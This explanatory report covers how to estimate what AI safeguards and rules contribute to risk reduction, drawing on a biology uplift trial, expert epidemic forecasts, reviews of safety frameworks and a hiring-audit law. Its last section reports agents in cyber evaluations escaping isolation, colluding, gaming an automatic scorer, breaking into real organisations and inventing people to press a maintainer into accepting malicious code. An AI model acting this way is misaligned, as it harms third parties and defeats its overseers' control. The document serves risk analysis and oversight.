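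The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, who were randomly assigned to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. The control group of 76 had the internet but no AI. The other 77 also had the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off.

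Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

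Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had completed the tasks, that group would have had the higher success rate.

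Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task, including a warm-up and an extra task outside the core three.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
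| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |

No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all 153 participants, although growing cells came close. Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance. It is still the best single estimate from the trial, because it uses far more of the data than a comparison based on the nine people who completed everything.

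AI helps novices much more on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. An auditor who estimated the danger from written tests alone would probably have overestimated what novices could do with AI in mid-2025.

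### The most a safeguard could have been worth

For an audit, the internet-only group gives a no-AI baseline for novices, and the group with unprotected models gives the pre-mitigation level. Neither group used AI with its safeguards on, so the trial does not directly measure the safeguards' risk contribution. But it does limit how large that contribution could be. A filter that works only by denying people a model's help cannot remove more risk than the model adds:

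$$C_{\text{filter}} \leq R_{\text{unprotected model}} - R_{\text{no AI}}$$

A perfect filter would reach this limit, because every novice would have to fall back on the internet.

Suppose 1,000 novices like those in the trial attempt the core tasks. With the internet alone, about 66 would succeed. If unprotected AI multiplies that number by 1.32, 87 would succeed, so a perfect filter would prevent 21 successes. At the top of the multiplier's range, the filter would prevent 89. At the bottom, AI would mislead more people than it helped, so the filter would lead to about 20 more successes.

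The safeguards on mid-2025 models were therefore probably worth little against novices doing this kind of laboratory work, but the trial does not show that they were worth nothing. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than expected.

The limit also covers only one factor in the risk formula, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Active Site chose and paid the participants. Outside a trial, AI might persuade more people to try by making the work seem within their ability. If twice as many novices tried, the risk from novices would double even if each had the same chance of success as before. This possibility deserves some weight because participants with AI began more of the tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers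 tracked.

Some safeguards can also do more than deny access. A developer that notices a user planning an attack and tells the police may stop somebody who would have gone ahead without AI. A company that makes DNA to order can turn away a suspicious customer, even one who has never used a chatbot. These measures could push risk below the no-AI baseline, so an auditor can't use the trial to set an upper limit on their value.

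Researchers could measure the safeguards directly by adding a group whose models had them switched on. Righetti says the trial cost $1.9 million and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are there. Finding enough participants would be harder. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, based on the statistical test that Hong and colleagues used for planning. A longer trial, in which more people finished, could use fewer participants.

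### Skilled users and newer models

A trained biologist can spot a wrong DNA sequence and ask the model a better question, so AI may help experts in ways it did not help these novices. Righetti stresses that the trial tested only whether AI lets a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. He expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, partly because researchers would have to define success for work nobody has done before.

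Developers have compared experts working with and without AI, but mainly on written work. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better protocols with the model than with the internet alone, but even the best were not fully workable.

Even a modest benefit could matter more for experts because they start closer to success. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.4. An expert team with a 20% chance gains 8 percentage points, while a novice with a 1% chance gains 0.4. There are many more novices than expert teams, so an auditor would also have to estimate how many of each would try, which the trial did not measure.

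Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that a lack of hands-on skill protects the public. They argue that assessments relying on this idea create a false sense of security, and discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without personal teaching. But if novices can learn a step from videos, a filter on an AI model prevents less harm at that step. The Norwegian case shows that an amateur can succeed but not how often amateurs do, although even a very low success rate could be too high when the result could be an epidemic.

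The trial could have understated or overstated how useful AI would be to a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry one virus through the whole process, and AI might have helped with any of these. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and users with more practice might have got better results. On the other hand, real attackers would face obstacles that advice cannot remove. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

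AI companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of the trial, and much more capable ones have followed. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the trial, describes how agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological tools through a whole project, from planning an experiment to running automated equipment. The brief does not measure the danger it identifies, but such an agent could spare novices two of the main difficulties in the 2025 trial, knowing what to ask and recognising a bad answer.

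### What experts expected of a package of safeguards

The trial included only harmless laboratory work, so its results cannot be used to calculate the probability of an epidemic. Researchers have relied on expert estimates for that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

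Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI and the rules governing it.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make living influenza virus | 1.25% |
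| The same, with a package of safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package, advanced models would have to stay closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would have protections against jailbreaks. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk and the package removes 0.85 of them:

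$$\frac{1.25 - 0.4}{1.25 - 0.3} = \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 89\%$$

The package's achievement worth is 1.25/0.4, or about 3.1. Since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, reducing the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. These calculations use the median expert's figures, and a few much higher estimates could make the panel's average risk considerably larger.

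The 0.3% that the Institute calls a baseline is a forecast for 2028 that includes whatever AI systems and rules each expert expected by then, so it differs from both baselines in an audit. The package was largely a proposal. When the survey results came out in 2025, TIME noted that no law required DNA companies to screen the sequences they received. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, recommends universal screening of orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), including private-sector orders. The 89% is therefore an estimate of what a mostly proposed package would do about a hypothetical AI system, and an auditor can't use it as the contribution of the rules now in force.

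The 0.4% figure also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from each part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two parts work independently, and that the protections on models would stop 30% of the added risk and DNA screening 85%. Together they would leave about 10.5% of it, which matches the survey's result. Swapping the two percentages would give the same total. But dropping the model protections while keeping the screening would raise the annual risk by about 0.04 percentage points with the original percentages, and by about 0.57 points if they were swapped. To judge a proposal to drop one part, an auditor would need forecasts for the package with and without that part.

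If DNA screening also stops attackers who do not use AI, part of the 0.85-point reduction is in the epidemic risk that exists without AI, and the package removes less than 89% of the risk AI adds. The survey's estimate of the total reduction would still be useful, because the public benefits whichever kind of attacker the screening stops.

### How the forecasters did

Some of the forecasters' predictions can already be checked, though not yet those of an epidemic in 2028. Most participants in the first survey thought AI would not match the top team on the virology test until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that o3 had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

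TIME reported the result under a headline saying that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. AI has passed the test, but the current risk may differ from the 1.5% that the experts gave for that case. They were forecasting what a test score would imply, and o3 was one of the models in Active Site's trial, where novices gained little from it. The question also assumed that AI would pass by early 2026. An expert who had expected this after 2030 might have taken an early pass as a sign that AI would be far more powerful by 2028. The extra 1.2 percentage points would then include risk from later models as well as from the one that passed.

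The Institute's second study supports this doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 77 people, which they began collecting after Active Site approached them in August 2025. By then the test result had been public for months, yet the median estimate of annual epidemic risk was again 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should if anything have made the estimate higher than in the first survey. The comparison is rough because the panels had different members, but the second panel's median was far below 1.5%.

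The same 77 people predicted the result of the laboratory trial before they knew it.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, almost exactly what Hong and colleagues later estimated by pooling the tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be luck. The result is still a reason not to rank experts on a single measure, because a panel can be badly wrong about how often people succeed but roughly right about how much AI changes that rate.

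An audit mostly needs the difference in percentage points, and every group overestimated it. The virologists expected AI to add 10 points and the superforecasters expected 8, while the whole panel's median forecasts with and without AI differ by 15. The pooled estimate from the trial implies about 2 points.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems reasonable, because the question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people as well as attacks by novices, and the trial provided evidence only about novices.

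### When the errors point in opposite directions

The first panel underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the second overestimated how much mid-2025 AI would help novices. Errors like these sometimes cancel out in a forecast of total risk, but that does not make the forecast reliable for judging a safeguard.

Suppose an expert in early 2025 gives AI a 20% chance of passing the virology test within a year and thinks a model that passes will triple novices' success, a 200% increase. She therefore expects AI to increase their success by 0.2 × 200%, or 40%. AI passes the test and the increase is 32%, so her overall forecast is close. A regulator then asks her what a filter on the new model is worth. Because she knows the model has passed, she answers that a perfect filter would prevent the full 200% increase, which is about six times the actual increase.

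This reverses the pattern in the American reactor study, where comparisons were more reliable than the total. Here one mistake is about when AI will reach a certain level, and the other is about what it can do at that level. The two mistakes offset each other in the total, but only the second affects the estimate of a filter's value today.

The auditor cannot fix these errors with one correction. If she halved every estimate of risk because the second panel had overestimated how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, she would still expect dangerous capabilities years too late. The panel now expects the trial's AI group to have a success rate of 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts could be too low if the forecasters still underestimate how fast AI improves, or too high if they still overestimate how much it helps in a laboratory.

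Relying on the best forecasters helps only a little. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median epidemic risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole panel. But the middle half of the panel's estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Waiting to see what happens in 2028 won't show which figure is right either, because even if the risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that the year passes without an epidemic.

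Agreement among forecasters can also mislead. The panel's estimates moved much closer together after members learned the trial result and saw one another's answers. The trial result was evidence, but some members may also have moved towards the group, which would add no information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, describes checking expert estimates against known outcomes as an unresolved challenge. Estimates from SaferAI's Delphi study still need this check, even though *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the study's procedure as a way to reduce overconfidence. Estimates from AI models that simulate experts need it too, because the models can repeat the experts' mistakes.

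The forecasts are more useful when a measurement can replace one of the guesses. Parry and colleagues asked how the risk of an epidemic would change if repeating the trial with newer models gave different results.

| Success with AI in a repeated trial | Median forecast of annual epidemic risk | Increase over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, about the 2025 result | 0.3% | – |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.4 percentage points |
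| 50% | 1.3% | 1.0 percentage point |

The figure in the last row is close to the first survey's estimate of 1.25% for AI that lets half of non-experts make influenza. The trial's tasks are easier than making influenza, but the two panels seem to have had similar views of how dangerous widespread laboratory skill would be. They were much less reliable in judging whether AI had already provided that skill.

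An auditor could use the forecasters' estimates of how risk depends on skill, and measure skill in a trial. The 2025 trial found that AI increased novices' success by roughly zero, so safeguards that only deny access to AI would have removed little novice risk. If a repeat with 2026 models found 25% success with AI and 5% without, perfect safeguards of this kind might reduce annual risk by up to 0.4 percentage points, and forecasters would probably infer that skilled users gained too. Anyone can test the table's first column, but its estimates of epidemic risk are still guesswork.

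Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the written tests that developers use in between. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good classifiers take months to develop. Using the safeguards early would also show how often they refuse legitimate scientific questions, a drawback that neither the trial nor the epidemic forecasts account for.

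## What reviews of the written rules show

Trials and expert panels have covered only a few dangers. For most AI rules, the best public evidence is the text of the rule, and several research groups have read these texts closely. A company's policy shows whether the company has promised a measure, how precisely it has described that measure, and who has to carry it out. An auditor needs this information to put the measure in a risk model, but it doesn't show how much harm the measure prevents, just as a hospital's hand-washing policy doesn't show its infection rate.

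### Scores for twelve frameworks

The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks under a pledge made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them) each count for a quarter of the total. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 25% for sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises score higher than statements that the company "may consider" something.

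Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the other eleven would score 51%, so most could greatly improve their written rules this way. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its score is for an earlier version.

Nine companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and the median score was also 0%. Only Anthropic scored above 25%, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but the reviewers could not tell whether this person makes the decisions or challenges the people who do. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it places its framework under the company's independent internal audit. Microsoft did not make clear whether those auditors would examine the risks themselves or only the paperwork.

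Other dangerous industries use such roles to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. These roles reduce risk indirectly. For example, an internal auditor may discover that somebody switched off a filter a month ago. Once the filter is running again, her work helps prevent whatever harm the filter blocks.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that raising the median score to 51% could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. The scores cannot test that assumption because they record only whether a framework describes a process. A company can score well for defining danger thresholds even if it sets them too high to detect any danger. The reviewers also chose to weight the four areas equally, though nobody has shown that each prevents a similar amount of harm.

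Companies may also do more or less than they write down. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the report in which developers usually publish them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, doing best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting their models from theft.

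Rankings depend on what reviewers choose to count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third in their ranking.

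### Presence and precision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also from December, covers the same twelve companies but only records which of nine elements each policy contains. Comparing the two reviews shows how much a review's findings can depend on whether the reviewer counts promises or grades them.

| Element | Policies that contain it, according to METR | Scores from Stelling and colleagues |
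|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | 12 | Best score 40% |
| Accountability | 12 | Median of 0% for a risk executive; seven companies at 0% for internal audit |
| Protection of the model from theft | 11 | From 0% to 74% |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Best score 50% for verbal thresholds; eight companies at 10% or below for numerical ones |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Best score 50% |

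xAI's policy is one of the eleven that METR counts as covering theft. Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% on that subject, because xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A regulator who relied on the first review would record the protection as present. From the second, she would learn that she knew almost nothing about it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared the frameworks of five American and British developers in versions dated April to September 2025. It found no published framework for three Chinese developers. Most of the thresholds and safeguard standards were qualitative. Anthropic, for example, required its stronger safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse but gave no figure for how often an attempt could succeed. OpenAI gave what the institute calls illustrative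 examples of safeguards, although it had also published details of the safeguards on its latest model.

Vague wording makes a rule's risk contribution impossible to calculate. An auditor has to compare what a company would do under the rule with what it would do otherwise. If a company writes that it may pause development "as appropriate", it could keep that promise by pausing or by carrying on, so the auditor can't tell what it would do under the rule. The promise might still influence somebody at the company, but the auditor would need evidence from inside to know.

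A small edit to Google DeepMind's framework removed information an auditor needs. Version 2.0 included a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". An auditor could have estimated when a model would cross the first threshold and which safeguards would then apply, but could only guess under the new wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Google DeepMind's actual practice may not have changed, but outsiders cannot tell without an explanation.

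A precise rule may also do little to reduce risk. In August 2025, xAI set two numerical limits for its models. They were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone with access to the tests could check both limits, but a model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would meet the second. The Future of Life Institute points out that xAI had not tied either limit to a way harm might occur or to a particular safeguard.

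The reviewers disagree about which rules contain numbers. xAI's limit on restricted questions looks like a measurable standard for refusals, yet Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for numerical standards on safeguards against misuse. They may have treated the limit as a measure of the model's danger instead, as the Future of Life Institute did.

### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

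Reviews of government rules can also check whether people obey them, as researchers have tried to do for New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Under the law, employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit reports an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

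In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues explain that the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other judgments, including those of staff. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, and two companies can rent the same software while only one falls under the law. The result therefore doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call it *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who break the law.

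An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not cover its use, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. Other employers may have abandoned the software because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had become reluctant to use such tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

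All these employers look the same to a job seeker, but the law affected them differently. It changed nothing for companies that never used the software. At companies that gave it up because of the law, people took over reviewing applications. Whether that reduced discrimination depends on whether those people are fairer than the software, and no law requires employers to disclose how biased their human reviewers are. The law could therefore have reduced or increased discrimination at employers that appear in the data only as missing audits.

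Later evidence suggests that at least some of the employers that disclosed nothing were breaking the law. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". According to the audit's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

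The audits that employers do publish are also hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Missing data could also change the ratios. In the earlier example, suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 50 of 150 women, and their ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could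 often lower a tool's ratio below 0.8.

They also noticed employers and auditors overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the earlier figures may no longer exist for researchers who want to know whether ratios improved under the law. Researchers would also need to compare hiring before and after the law, preferably against similar employers elsewhere, because hiring in New York might have improved without it.

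### From compliance to risk contribution

Compliance figures can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a rule requires each of $n$ similar developers to adopt a safeguard. If $E$ is the harm the safeguard prevents at one developer in a year, and $\Delta c$ is the share of developers who have it only because of the rule, then the rule's contribution is roughly:

$$C = n \times \Delta c \times E$$

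A compliance study measures the share of developers who have the safeguard, which may be much larger than $\Delta c$. In an invented example, a safeguard prevents $10 million of harm a year at each of twelve developers. Under one rule, 90% comply, but 85% would have adopted the safeguard anyway, so the rule prevents 12 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $6 million of harm a year. Under another rule, for an equally useful safeguard, only 20% comply, but none of them would have adopted it otherwise. That rule prevents $24 million of harm a year, so a regulator who chose between the two by compliance rate would keep the less valuable one.

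If nobody follows a rule, $\Delta c$ is zero and so is the contribution, however good the safeguard would be. The exception is a rule that changes behaviour in some other way, as happened when employers stopped using hiring software. If nobody can tell who follows the rule, its contribution is unknown rather than zero, which is a poor reason to repeal it. If $E$ is close to zero, even perfect compliance achieves almost nothing, as with the hydrogen recombiners in American reactors.

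$E$ is the hardest of these to find in a document. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under an international scheme. Few of them systematically check whether the controls they describe match what happens in practice. For the others, even someone who read every internal policy might find no evidence about the size of the effect.

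### What outside auditors may see

An outside auditor with enough access could supply some of the missing evidence, but Local Law 144 gives auditors little access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues report that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's internal systems and training data. The law requires employers to get an audit but places no obligation on vendors.

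California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to write, publish and comply with a framework, which a court could then enforce. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Because each developer writes the standard it must comply with, a developer that promises less has less to violate. The penalty could therefore encourage the vague wording that makes frameworks hard to audit.

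Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Their value for estimating risk will depend on what auditors have to check. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with its framework can confirm that a filter is running, which a model of the filter's effect would otherwise have to assume. But the developer could pass every year without anyone estimating how much harm the filter prevents.

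The European Commission has more direct powers under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code. It may do this to check compliance when a developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale. A risk investigation could estimate how much the safeguards affect the risk, although the article does not require this.

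The EU's Code of Practice calls for risk estimates, but developers don't have to include them in the tiers they use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They do have to define those tiers by what a model can do. A developer could therefore accept a risk because its model scored below a certain level on a test, without saying how likely harm was at that level.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments, mostly to compliance checks. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, which could be more useful to a risk auditor because it could produce a miss rate. But OpenAI kept the right to decide when testing was necessary and whether good enough testers were available.

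METR had access to unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and it assessed the level of risk as well as compliance. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all twelve scored 0% on that criterion. An evaluator who found that a safeguard did not reduce risk might therefore need the company's permission to report it.

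## Incidents caused by the evaluations themselves

Frontier safety frameworks depend on tests of what a model can do. In 2026 some of those tests led to attacks on real organisations, so there is now public evidence of a safety measure adding risk.

The tests measured hacking skill. In such a test, the tester tells the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The tester usually switches off the filters that would block dangerous requests. The model then works as an *agent*, choosing its own steps and running software for hours without supervision. If it can reach the internet, little except its own judgement stops it from attacking other people's computers.

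### Three investigations

The largest incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of very difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

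The agents obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating but wrongly predicted that the scorer would reject it, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 *runs*, each a single attempt by a model at a test, in which its Claude models could have got online. In three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration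 error had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its hacking challenges had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took a total of 19 such actions in 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

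### Why the rates cannot be combined

Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 runs, a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.2). AISI counted affected runs instead of incidents. By that count, Anthropic had six, or 4.3 per 100,000 (1.6 to 9.3). AISI's rate was 8,200 per 100,000 (4,000 to 14,600), about 1,900 times as high.

A combined rate for Anthropic and AISI would not describe either organisation's tests. Adding the two sets together gives 16 affected runs in 141,128, or 11 per 100,000, which is more than double Anthropic's rate and about a seven-hundredth of AISI's. The two organisations' test conditions differed in almost every way that matters, and OpenAI's differed from both.

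| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Restricted, but agents got round the restrictions |
| Safeguards | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training kept | Developers' hacking classifiers off | Fewer than on released models |
| Models involved in the incidents | Three Claude models | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | Mainly an unreleased research model |
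| Detection | Search of old records | Security alert, then a review of every run | Security alert eight days after the attack began |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation | Any action outside the test's limits, even if it failed | One large breach |

Internet access probably accounts for much of the gap. Every agent in AISI's test had it, but Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model *might* have had it. If only 1,000 of those runs had a working connection (an invented figure), the rate among them would be 6 in 1,000, or 140 times the published rate.

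The rate of affected runs also varied widely by model. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had nine affected runs out of 43 (21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%), GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35, and the other five models had none out of 44.

All these intervals are calculated as if no run influenced another, but several did. An agent in AISI's test left accounts and instructions online, and later agents used them. OpenAI (2026) adds, in its own account of the test, that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left in public by another company's agent. The intervals are therefore too narrow. The Hugging Face attack is an extreme case, because it involved about 700 runs but most of those agents joined an effort that others had started. An auditor who treated the runs as 700 independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident in the result.

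### One fault behind several reports

All of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that several AI developers pay to assess their models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes these disclosures to one issue. Irregular had made up a business name for a fictional target and did not notice that it matched a real web address. The test also had an internet connection that should have been closed. Models from several customers found the real site, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. This was a common-cause failure, in which one supplier's mistake affected three competitors.

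Irregular's explanation covers only some of the incidents. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios, and the matching name appeared in only one. All three had the open connection. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts complained that Irregular left key questions unanswered, and notes that the company did not say how many incidents there had been in total.

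Public databases also group these cases differently. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the three developers' cases in a single entry. The AI Incident Database lists Meta's case separately and links to it from *Incident 1633*, its entry on the AISI test. The total could reasonably be three if counted by company, at least six if counted by incident, or one if counted by open connection.

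An auditor should count victims to estimate damage, but to estimate how often testers make this kind of mistake, she should count the mistake once, however many models encountered it. Counting it once leaves her with much less information. For three independent events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a factor of 14, while for one event it runs from 0.03 to 5.6, a factor of about 220.

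### Incidents that nobody noticed

These counts include only incidents that somebody found, and investigators found several late. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, and learned of the problem because one agent sent data through an anonymity network, which set off a general security alarm. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

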